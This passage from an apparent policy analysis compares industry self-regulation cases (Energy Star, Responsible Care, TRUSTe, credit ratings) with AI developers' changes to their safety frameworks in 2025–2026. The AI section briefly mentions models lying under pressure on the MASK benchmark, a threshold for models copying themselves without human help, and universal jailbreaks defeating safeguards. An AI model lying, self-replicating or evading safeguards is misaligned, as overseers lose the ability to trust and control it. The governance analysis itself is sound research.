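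Later applications were deliberately absurd. One was for a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, described as "surprisingly quiet". The application went through an automated system that flagged only unusual energy data, and EPA officials said probably nobody had read the description. Another certified product was a room air cleaner, which the fictitious manufacturer's website showed as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached.

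The requirements called for independent verification of only four of the 20 products, and this stopped a false claim only when someone contacted the tester. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after the designated testing organisation told them it had never tested the fan. A similar check stopped a light bulb. For the air cleaner, the investigators left out the file number of a required safety test, and officials accepted an e-mail saying that the product met the standard. The investigators received no answer about the fourth product, a string of decorative lights submitted with results from an invented laboratory.

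GAO did not estimate how many real manufacturers lied. Its investigators wrote applications that would meet the requirements on paper, and they examined only the controls applied before certification. Officials replied that products were also tested after they went on sale and that companies tested their competitors' products. Such checks had caught some real cases. In 2008, for example, LG Electronics reached an agreement with the Department of Energy about how to test certain refrigerators after competitors complained. But the EPA acknowledged that its own tests of products on sale covered only those that sold in high volumes. Competitors also can't buy and test an AI model that hasn't been released.

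In December 2009, during the investigation, the EPA published a plan to have approved laboratories and trade organisations test products in most categories before certification. The Department of Energy and the EPA also promised more testing after GAO briefed them, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Uncovering Flaws in the Energy Star Program*. The department issued subpoenas to three companies whose lamps failed to meet federal efficiency standards. Graham's *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher* reported that the agencies were making the programme less vulnerable to fraud and described the previous arrangement as an honour system. These reforms concerned how products were checked against the requirements, which the agencies had always written themselves.

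### Whether it helps to disclose the conflict

An easier response to a conflict of interest is to leave it in place and disclose it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, observe that virtually all policies against conflicts of interest include disclosure. When AI companies assess their own models, the conflict is in effect disclosed too, since any careful reader knows who did the assessment. The hope is that readers will discount what they are told by the right amount.

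Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. According to *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, an article in the medical trade press, 146 students took part, and the six jars held between $10.01 and $27.06. Students acting as estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds and earned more the closer their estimates were to its true value. Students acting as advisers could examine the jars properly and suggested a value to the estimators.

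Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?* describes the experiment's three conditions. In the first, advisers earned more when the estimators were accurate, so their interests aligned. In the second, advisers earned more when the estimators guessed high, and the estimators did not know this. In the third, advisers had the same conflict of interest, but the estimators were told about it.

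Advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict of interest, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and that they may feel less obliged to be fair once they have warned the audience.

In a dissertation with the same title, Cain explains that a disclosure works only if people can judge how much the conflict has influenced the advice and then correct for it. The estimators would have found this hard because even a number that people know to be irrelevant can affect their judgement. In one study that Cain cites, people added 400 to the last three digits of their telephone number, treated the sum as a year and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. People whose sum gave a later year tended to guess a later date.

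Disclosure may even increase trust. Cain cites research in which managers who disclosed bad news about future earnings seemed more credible, at least in the short term. Anthropic usefully admitted that its assessments had become more subjective than it would like, but the admission might also have made some readers more willing to accept the verdict that followed.

Later experiments partly support the original result. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found further evidence for both explanations of why advisers exaggerate. They also found that people's tendency to discount biased advice too little can be remedied by showing them biased and unbiased advice side by side. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, again used coin jars but gave the advisers reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse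 and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Other researchers have found that disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews the disagreement and notes that feedback, sanctions or social norms reduced the harm in some experiments. Cain and Banker argue that disclosure works best in laboratories when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection seems fair, because safety reports often contain no deliberate lies, and when they do, readers rarely know it.

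The coin-jar result should not be applied too directly to AI companies, because students guessing at coins have little in common with journalists and rival researchers who can study a company's report for weeks. But both groups know the likely direction of the bias and have no good way to judge its size. An independent assessment beside the company's own would give readers the kind of comparison that helped in the 2011 experiment.

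### Auditors who believe their own verdicts

Many of the false readings in Gujarat were probably deliberate, since people know when they haven't taken a measurement. Psychologists who study auditing worry more about biases that auditors don't notice. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, an account they call moral seduction theory.

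In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether people only say what suits their side or come to believe it. They compared participants' public statements with private judgements that participants had clear incentives to make objectively. Affiliation with an interested party influenced both, and the two were consistent, so participants apparently believed their biased assessments. If this also happens to evaluators inside an AI company, neither hiring honest people nor penalising lies will remove the bias.

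Loose wording makes the problem worse. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argue in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, as summarised by Management And Accounting Web, that even slight ambiguity can bias judgements, so stricter accounting standards are unlikely to help much. A chimney reading leaves less room for bias than a judgement about whether a model "removes existing bottlenecks" to cyberattacks.

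The Gujarat trial gives some grounds for optimism. Duflo and colleagues presented it partly as a test of the claim that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The auditors in the trial became much more accurate when their incentives changed. But the trial mainly shows that incentives can reduce false readings of measurable quantities. It is unclear how well they would reduce sincere bias when the standard is ambiguous.

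### When the limit itself can move

In all these studies, the people being tested could not change the standard. The Gujarat plants could not change the pollution limits, the fictitious manufacturers could not rewrite the Energy Star requirements, and an adviser could not alter the number of coins in a jar. The experiments varied who did the checking, how the checkers were paid and what the audience knew, but not who could change the standard. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often an organisation about to fail a standard would change it instead of misreporting the result.

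The Gujarat data suggest why a good check might miss industry influence on the standard. When Duflo and colleagues saw many reported readings just below the limit, they considered whether industry had influenced the regulator to set the limit where plants would narrowly pass. They could reject this explanation because the true readings did not cluster there and many were far above the limit.

If the plants had been able to raise the limit, they could have polluted as before and still passed with accurate readings. More accurate checks might increase the temptation to raise it, because plants could no longer buy a false pass. An experiment to measure that temptation would have to let some participants control the pass mark and then make compliance expensive. Industries that wrote their own standards have sometimes faced those conditions in practice.

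## Studies of industries that set or checked their own standards

Economists have studied Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's environmental and safety programme, more closely than most industry-written standards. US law requires chemical plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners belong to the programme, so researchers can compare members with other companies without relying on members' own accounts of their compliance. The evidence from privacy seals, credit ratings and bank accounting is thinner, but it includes cases in which somebody changed the standard while compliance was becoming expensive.

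| Case | Who wrote the standard | Who checked compliance | Who could change the standard | Who published the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The trade association, though each company set its own targets | Each company | The trade association | The company and the association |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | The trade association, as before | Outside auditors | The trade association | The company and the association |
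| TRUSTe, a privacy seal for websites | TRUSTe | TRUSTe, for a fee from the website | TRUSTe | TRUSTe and the website, by displaying the seal |
| Credit ratings | The rating agency | The rating agency, usually for a fee from the borrower | The rating agency | The rating agency |
| IAS 39, an accounting standard for financial assets | An international board | Banks and their auditors | The board | Banks |

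### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so a careless company's accidents also hurt the reputations of careful ones. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made its Responsible Care code a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, finds that trade associations impose them only in industries that the public and the government consider untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control.

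The association's codes contained over 100 management practices, which specified procedures but not the results companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive.

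In principle the association would expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox studied whether such a programme could work without penalties. They followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, the EPA's public database of the emissions that plants report. Because some chemicals are much more harmful than others, they weighted each one by the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency rules, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They also estimated how much a plant of the same size and in the same branch of the industry would normally emit that year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were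 above or below that estimate.

About 130 of some 1,500 companies belonged to the programme in 1990. Members tended to be larger and better known than other companies, as expected, since such companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also tended to pollute more than other companies in the same branch of the industry. Some may have joined to learn from cleaner competitors, and others for protection, since a member that had an accident could argue that it had followed accepted practice. If so, membership was a sign of a dirtier company, and outsiders who took it as a sign of a clean one were wrong.

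After joining, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, relative to the norm for their size and branch. This result disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for all lasting differences between companies or between plants. With those controls, they could estimate the programme's effect only from the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They were therefore cautious about claiming that membership made companies worse, and more confident that it had not made them better.

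The slow progress may have other explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990 than they were. They would then have had fewer easy reductions left to make. The statistical models also explained only a small part of the variation between plants, because emissions tend to fall abruptly when a plant installs new equipment and then stay flat for years.

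Across the industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, companies outside Responsible Care improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of activists and other outsiders to companies that had not joined. In that case, it could have reduced pollution without improving its members' performance, and a comparison between members and non-members would miss the benefit.

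### Dirtier plants but safer ones

The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger thought that King and Lenox had not solved the problem of who chooses to join. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's own study, explains that the resulting error could go either way. The programme would look worse than it was if companies that found it hard to cut pollution joined to get help, and better than it was if companies that were about to cut pollution anyway joined for the publicity. The two economists also distrusted some of the production figures that King and Lenox had used to estimate the size of plants in earlier years, because a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

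Their solution relies on the fact that a company joins with all its plants at once. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow, because it already has to do some of the work. If Dow then joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant for a reason unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Comparing many such plants with similar plants owned by non-members gives a better estimate of the effect of membership itself. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another, and it doesn't work for companies with a single plant. For those, the researchers relied on other clues, such as whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

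The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase would cancel three to four years of that decline. The early version found no change on average under most methods, and a 7–9% increase in air pollution per employee under some. The two versions measure slightly different things, but the gap between their results is a reason not to rely on the exact figure. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

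The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Their presentation of the research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, defines a reportable accident as one that kills at least one person or puts three in hospital. When they instead matched members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

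A plausible reason for the difference is who suffers the harm. An explosion injures a company's own workers, wrecks its equipment and stops production, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people. A company therefore has reason to follow advice on preventing explosions even if nobody enforces it, but following advice on cutting emissions often costs it more than it gains. If this is right, the safety codes succeeded largely because they required little that a well-informed company would not have done anyway. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the theory of self-written standards. It also matters for AI, because a developer has its own reasons to prevent the theft of its models or embarrassing failures in front of customers, and fewer reasons to pay for precautions that mainly protect strangers.

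### What changed when outside auditors arrived

The association first tried voluntary peer review, which began in 1996. Reviewers from other companies in the industry checked whether a member had suitable management systems, but they did not measure emissions or look for breaches of the law.

The programme required member companies to make their environmental and safety policies public. To test whether they did, the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, telephoned 192 members' plants in 1992 with nine questions about those policies. According to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, two years after peer review began, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

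In 2002 the association decided to require certification by outside auditors. One of several reasons was that laws and regulations by then covered 75% of what the original codes required, up from 13% in 1988, so membership no longer set a company apart. Academic criticism may also have contributed. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the programme replied to King and Lenox's findings by saying it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

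The requirement for outside audits took effect in 2005. Every member had to pass an audit of its headquarters and some of its plants by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. The association still set the codes, and only the checking changed hands. The reform is therefore a fairly good test of how much an outside check adds.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared changes in emissions at members' plants after 2005 with changes at other chemical plants over the same years. Anything that affected the whole industry, such as a recession or a new federal rule, should appear in both groups and cancel out. The study covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions in any of several models based on different assumptions. Emissions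 were falling in both groups, and in a 2013 draft of the study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado), the members' plants did not improve any faster once auditors arrived.

In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic examined 1,136 plants over the same period and also found no significant change in accidents that they could attribute to certification. Their conference paper had suggested that members were already following the safety rules out of self-interest, so auditors had little to add. It also found that by the later period members no longer had significantly fewer accidents than other companies, perhaps because the rest of the industry had caught up.

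Neither result proves that the audits achieved nothing, because a real effect could be too small to detect when emissions vary so much from year to year. But the design of the American audits gives good reason to expect little effect. A company could earn its certificate by showing that it had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing progress towards them, without having to meet any particular level of emissions. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, were supposed to measure the pollution itself.

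Some evidence is more favourable. The new audits were modelled on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also certifies management systems rather than results. Vidovic and colleagues' draft reviews the research on ISO 14001 and identifies studies by Potoski and Prakash and by Toffel as the most systematic. Both found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. However, companies choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, while every member of the chemical association had to be audited. The plants that volunteer may be the ones most ready to benefit, and statistical corrections may not fully remove that difference.

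### Expulsion and the regulator in the background

King and Lenox concluded that a code probably needs penalties administered by informed outsiders. Lenox and Jennifer Nash later compared four trade association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 companies in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. Their results, summarised in Lenox's *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003), showed that dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one programme, while cleaner ones were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

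This is suggestive, but there were only four programmes, and they differed in many other ways. Lenox presents the link with expulsion as speculation. Expulsion also works only if membership is worth keeping. A company that expects to be expelled can leave first, and the association then has no power over it.

The American nuclear power industry adopted a stronger form of self-regulation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave its assessment of a member to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of the institute, considered it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He also listed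 advantages that the chemical industry did not have: there were fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the regulator could punish a member that ignored the institute.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) tested the importance of the regulator on a much larger scale. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, including plants that had told the EPA they would police themselves. Some of the plants that made this commitment did comply better afterwards. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less likely if they had a poor compliance record.

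Short and Toffel also found that commitments worked better when a plant had made them without an explicit threat of punishment. They argue that threats can undermine a company's own sense of obligation. It is also possible that regulators threaten the plants they have most reason to distrust, which would be less likely to keep their commitments even without a threat. Either way, regular inspection and explicit threats had different effects, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it. The plants' position differs from that of a company that writes both the promise and the rule, because the plants had to obey the Clean Air Act whatever they promised.

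### Seals and ratings paid for by the people they judge

TRUSTe issued the best-known privacy seal on the early web. Websites paid the company to check their privacy practices against TRUSTe's own requirements, and those that passed could display the seal. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, compared TRUSTe's certifications with ratings from SiteAdvisor, which automatically tested websites for problems such as harmful downloads and unwanted e-mail. By those ratings, certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones.

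Edelman argues that seals don't make sites dishonest, but that a site people have reason to distrust gains more from a seal and so will be keen to buy one that is easy to get. Polluters may have joined Responsible Care for a similar reason. The difference between certified and uncertified sites remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that certified sites had more opportunities to misbehave because they were larger and did more with their visitors. Sites with a rival seal, BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, did better. In TRUSTe's defense, SiteAdvisor tested for things that a privacy seal never covered, though most visitors probably did not make that distinction.

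TRUSTe also told the public that it recertified every site each year, but it did not. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, charged that TRUSTe had skipped the annual check in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. The commission could act because TRUSTe had made a specific, false statement about its checks. If TRUSTe had changed its rules to require recertification every five years, and said so, the commission would have had no false statement to punish.

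Neither study of TRUSTe's conduct shows that fees were to blame, because the seal was never free. Credit ratings provide a better test. A rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. For decades agencies sold their ratings to investors, who wanted them to be accurate. In the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, which prefer high ratings. Moody's changed first, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

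In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave to the same bonds, so that differences between borrowers could not explain the result. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

The increase in S&P's ratings was concentrated among bonds for which it could expect larger fees or whose issuers were financially weaker. An agency trying to please valuable or anxious customers would produce this pattern. S&P may instead have been correcting overly strict ratings around the same time, and higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, but a general correction would not obviously be concentrated among these bonds. S&P had the same power to write and apply its criteria before and after the change in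 who paid, so that change was apparently enough to make its judgements more generous.

### When somebody changed the standard

S&P also provides one of the clearest examples of a certifier relaxing its criteria to win business, in its ratings of commercial mortgage-backed securities. These are bonds backed by a pool of loans on offices, shops, hotels and similar buildings. The bonds come in layers, and the lowest layers protect those above by taking the first losses if borrowers default. The rating agency decides how large this cushion must be for the top layer to get the highest rating. Issuers want a small cushion because it lets them sell more of the pool as top-rated bonds.

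An important measure of a loan's safety is the building's yearly income divided by the yearly loan payments. As a precaution, S&P's published method assumed higher payments than the borrower was actually making. Suppose a building earns $1.2 million and the actual payments are $1 million, but S&P assumes payments of $1.2 million. The ratio is then 1.0, which leaves no margin. If S&P instead averages the actual and assumed payments to get $1.1 million, the ratio rises to about 1.09, and the loan looks safer even though nothing about the building has changed.

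According to January 2015 orders from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), S&P made this kind of switch in 2011 while trying to gain market share. It continued to publish figures based on the stricter method, so investors who read the reports could not know that the ratings were based on a looser one, as with the secret revision in the worked example. S&P agreed to pay the SEC more than $58 million and to stop rating the main type of these securities for a year.

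In July 2011 S&P reviewed its method and withdrew its ratings from a large deal that was about to be sold. The deal collapsed, and issuers then avoided S&P. Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, found that after damaging its reputation, S&P eased its standards relative to its competitors and regained some of the business it had lost.

Baghai and Becker studied one agency in one market, and issuers may have come back for reasons other than generous ratings. Their result still bears on the theory that the fear of losing customers keeps certifiers honest. S&P's customers were the issuers, so it had to repair its reputation with people who gained from lenient ratings and who held it against the agency that it had upset a deal.

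An independent standard-setter can also yield to pressure. The International Accounting Standards Board, a private body in London, writes accounting rules for companies in many countries, and the banks that apply its rules cannot change them. Under IAS 39, its standard for financial assets at the time, a bank had to report assets held for trading at their current market price and record any fall in price as a loss. These losses became enormous during the 2008 financial crisis.

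European politicians demanded relief, and the European Commission was prepared to write its own exemption for European banks. On 13 October 2008 the International Accounting Standards Board amended IAS 39 without its usual public consultation. In rare circumstances, banks could move certain assets out of the trading category and stop marking them down to the market price. They could also backdate the move to 1 July. A bank with a bond that had dropped from 95 in July to 70 could leave the loss of 25 out of its profits.

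*Reclassification of Financial Assets under IAS 39* (Fiechter, 2011) examined the 2008 accounts of 219 European banks. About a third had used the new option to reclassify financial assets, which let them avoid substantial losses and report higher profits and more capital than they would have under the standard's old wording.

The amendment may not have been a mistake. American rules already allowed something similar in rare circumstances, so European banks had a reasonable complaint about unequal treatment. In a panic, market prices may also fall below what an asset will eventually pay, and economists recommend an escape clause for this sort of emergency. But the board changed the rule just as it began to hurt banks, and those that benefited were the ones with losses to avoid. The board's formal independence did not protect it from governments that could replace its rule with a weaker one,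 but it did ensure that the change was made in public, so Fiechter could identify which banks had used it and what they had gained.

### How far this carries over to AI companies

The studies agree most on who signs up. Polluters joined Responsible Care and questionable websites bought the TRUSTe seal when both programs were easy to join and hard to get expelled from. This supports the theoretical argument that merely having a safety framework is only weak evidence in a company's favour.

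Studies conflict on whether self-regulation changes companies' behaviour. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme seems to have prevented accidents but not pollution. Outside certification had no measurable effect on its members, although similar certificates were associated with cleaner plants elsewhere. Much of this makes sense if companies need outside pressure to follow their own rules except when the rules benefit them. But that explanation came after the results, and nobody has yet tested it by predicting which parts of a new code companies will follow.

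Measurement is the hardest part of applying these findings to AI. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims only because the law required plants to report their emissions to the Toxics Release Inventory. They note that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI has no equivalent inventory. King and Lenox decided against using accidents as a measure because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a single company. The catastrophes that AI frameworks are meant to prevent would be rarer still, so years without one would not show that a framework was working.

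Leading AI developers also have no comparison group. The chemical studies could compare participants with hundreds of companies outside the programme. Measuring how a safety framework affects a leading AI developer would require similar developers without one, and there are so few companies at the frontier that a single unusual one could change the result.

Violations are easier to notice when an industry has few companies. In an industry of 1,500 companies, a member that cut corners could hope that nobody would notice, whereas journalists and rivals watch each of the leading AI companies closely. In this respect AI looks more like nuclear power than like chemicals. But AI companies compete fiercely, while the nuclear companies hardly competed with one another. The nuclear companies' institute could also report a stubborn member to a regulator with the authority to close its plant, and AI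 companies would find such a regulator the hardest part of the nuclear arrangement to build for themselves.

An AI developer's position most resembles that of a rating agency, which also holds all four powers. But unlike S&P, which graded other companies' bonds and needed investors to keep trusting its grades, a developer grades its own product and can gain from a lenient grade even if no customer asks for one. A regulator needed access to internal records to establish what S&P had done with its formula. When a developer openly changes the wording of its framework, however, outsiders can compare the two versions and see what the company would have had to do under the old one.

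## How AI companies' safety frameworks changed when they became costly

Between April 2025 and May 2026, four leading developers either changed their safety frameworks shortly before releasing a new model or released a model that their framework appeared to forbid. In several of these cases, outsiders can compare dated versions of the framework and work out what the earlier rule would have required.

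Anthropic's wording in the table comes from the successive versions of its policy. Watchorn and Frederiksen, board members of the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, quote Google DeepMind's old and new text side by side. xAI's rule comes from *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks such commitments. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. MASK is a public test of how often a model lies when pressured to.

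| Developer and date | Earlier rule | Later rule | Model near release | Reason given | Who approved it | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards depend on the model's own capability level | OpenAI may adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | o3 and o4-mini | The rival would already have raised the risk | OpenAI | Consequence made conditional |
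| Anthropic, May 2025 | Protect the weights from most insiders | Protect them only from insiders without access to the systems that process them | Claude Opus 4 | Theft by employees adds little to the risks in question | Board, after consulting the trust | Looser safeguard |
| xAI, August 2025 | No release if the model lies more than half the time on MASK | Unchanged | Grok Code Fast 1 | The model was for coding | xAI | Rule left in place but not followed |
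| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold: the model cuts the cost of major cyberattacks at least tenfold | Threshold: the model helps enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Gemini 3 Pro | The old test problems would soon be too easy | Google DeepMind | Redefined threshold and different test |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals | Claude Mythos Preview | A lone pause could leave the least careful developers ahead | Board, after consulting the trust | Removed consequence |
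| Anthropic, April 2026 | The company selects outside reviewers in consultation with the trust | The trust must approve them and can request a review | Claude Mythos 5 | None in the change log | Board, after consulting the trust | Strengthened rule |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Threshold: significant help with weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Threshold: replacing a top specialist, for weapons at least as bad as COVID-19 | Claude Mythos 5 | The new wording fits the threat better | Board, after consulting the trust | Looser in one respect, stricter in another |

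### Rules that changed because they did not work

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, it also published a list of the ways it had fallen short of the old one. Besides the late tests and the unworkable sixfold margin, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Without these, a model can look less capable than it is. Anthropic began to track such gaps. This is good evidence of learning, because the company reported both the failure and the remedy, so outsiders could judge whether the remedy suited the failure.

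Another change in the same rewrite is harder to classify. Under the first policy, a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help would automatically trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that leads only to more testing and faster preparation, explaining that it no longer believed abilities at that level called for the stricter safeguards. It may have been right, but it had changed its opinion, and there was no failed test or missed deadline for an outsider to examine.

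In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another promise, which was to work out the tests for each of its numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by the time it built models that needed the safeguards of the level below. Anthropic said the promise would add needless complexity because dangerous capabilities don't fall neatly into levels. But two months later the company put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time, and the old promise would have required it to have the ASL-4 tests ready by then.

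ASL-3 security was meant to protect model weights from criminals and other attackers without state backing, and ASL-4 security to protect them from thieves working for governments. In March 2025, Anthropic added thresholds for when a model would need ASL-4. But it left the ASL-4 safeguards largely undefined until it replaced the whole scheme the following year, so the most expensive part of its standard never became a requirement that anyone could check.

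### A footnote eight days before a release

In the March 2025 version of its safety framework, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk", excluding only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May it amended a footnote to promise controls against "basic insider risk", meaning risk from people without standing or temporary access to the systems that process the weights. Anyone who had such access or could request it, including an ordinary employee, now counted as a sophisticated insider and fell outside the standard. The main text still listed employees among the attackers that the standard covered.

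Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. If Anthropic had failed to meet the standard, its policy would have required temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not find any, it would have had to delete the weights, and it would also have had to pause training comparable models until its security was good enough.

The company's reason for the change has some force. ASL-3 mainly addressed the danger that a model would help many people with little training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic argued that such people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats its safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them would not change the risk much. But the small number of possible thieves is less reassuring than Anthropic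 suggests, because one thief could publish the weights for everyone, and the company could not withdraw them, although it can repair a jailbreak.

Anthropic called the change a minor revision. Its change log gives the argument for the change but no result under the March wording, so a reader can't tell whether the company would have passed. Anthropic may have realised while preparing its defences that it had promised protection the threat didn't require, or it may have found that protection too hard to achieve in time. In either case, we would expect the same amendment at about the same date.

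### A new threshold and a harder test at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind changed what it counted as dangerous and how it measured the danger. Its February 2025 threshold for cyberattacks was based on how much the model reduced the cost of an attack. An outsider with access to the model could in principle test that by timing skilled attackers with and without its help. The September wording, "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", leaves far more to the judgement of whoever applies it, because they must estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do.

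The new threshold could be stricter in some cases. A model that cut the cost of attacks only fivefold would have stayed below the old threshold, but it could cross the new one if enough attackers used it. Harm is also what people ultimately care about, and a tenfold saving on an attack that defenders easily stop might not matter. In this case, neither the company nor its critics can show whether the change tightened or loosened the rule.

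The change of test is easier to assess. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, solved 11 of the 12 hard problems in the old set, according to Watchorn and Frederiksen, compared with 6 for earlier Gemini 2.5 models. It solved none of the 13 in the new set. Google DeepMind said it made the new problems because the old ones would soon be inadequate for measuring models' growing abilities. This is a normal reason to replace a test, because a test that nearly every new model passes can't distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

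The harder problems have the opposite weakness, because two models of quite different ability could both score zero. Neither set of problems measures how much money an attacker would save, so 11 out of 12 does not prove that Gemini 3 Pro crossed the February threshold, and Watchorn and Frederiksen say only that it may have. The results from both sets are public, so outsiders can at least see that harder problems, not a weaker model, caused the fall from 11 to zero. To settle whether the model crossed the threshold, Google DeepMind would also have to publish an estimate of the tenfold saving.

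### Anthropic's new thresholds for weapons and research

Anthropic's weapons threshold of May 2026 was looser than February's in one way and stricter in another. The February threshold covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new one requires a model to replace a specialist of a kind of whom only a few hundred exist, from start to finish, including designing, testing and spreading the weapon. That makes it looser, because replacing a team's best scientist is much harder than helping the team. It is stricter about damage, because it now covers weapons that could do harm comparable to that of COVID-19, rather than only those that could do far more.

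The change took effect on 26 May. On 9 June, in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. The reported uplift is close to the capability described in the February wording. This does not establish that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, which also required the more extreme damage. Anthropic would have told readers much more by stating the result under the February wording than it did by redrafting the definition.

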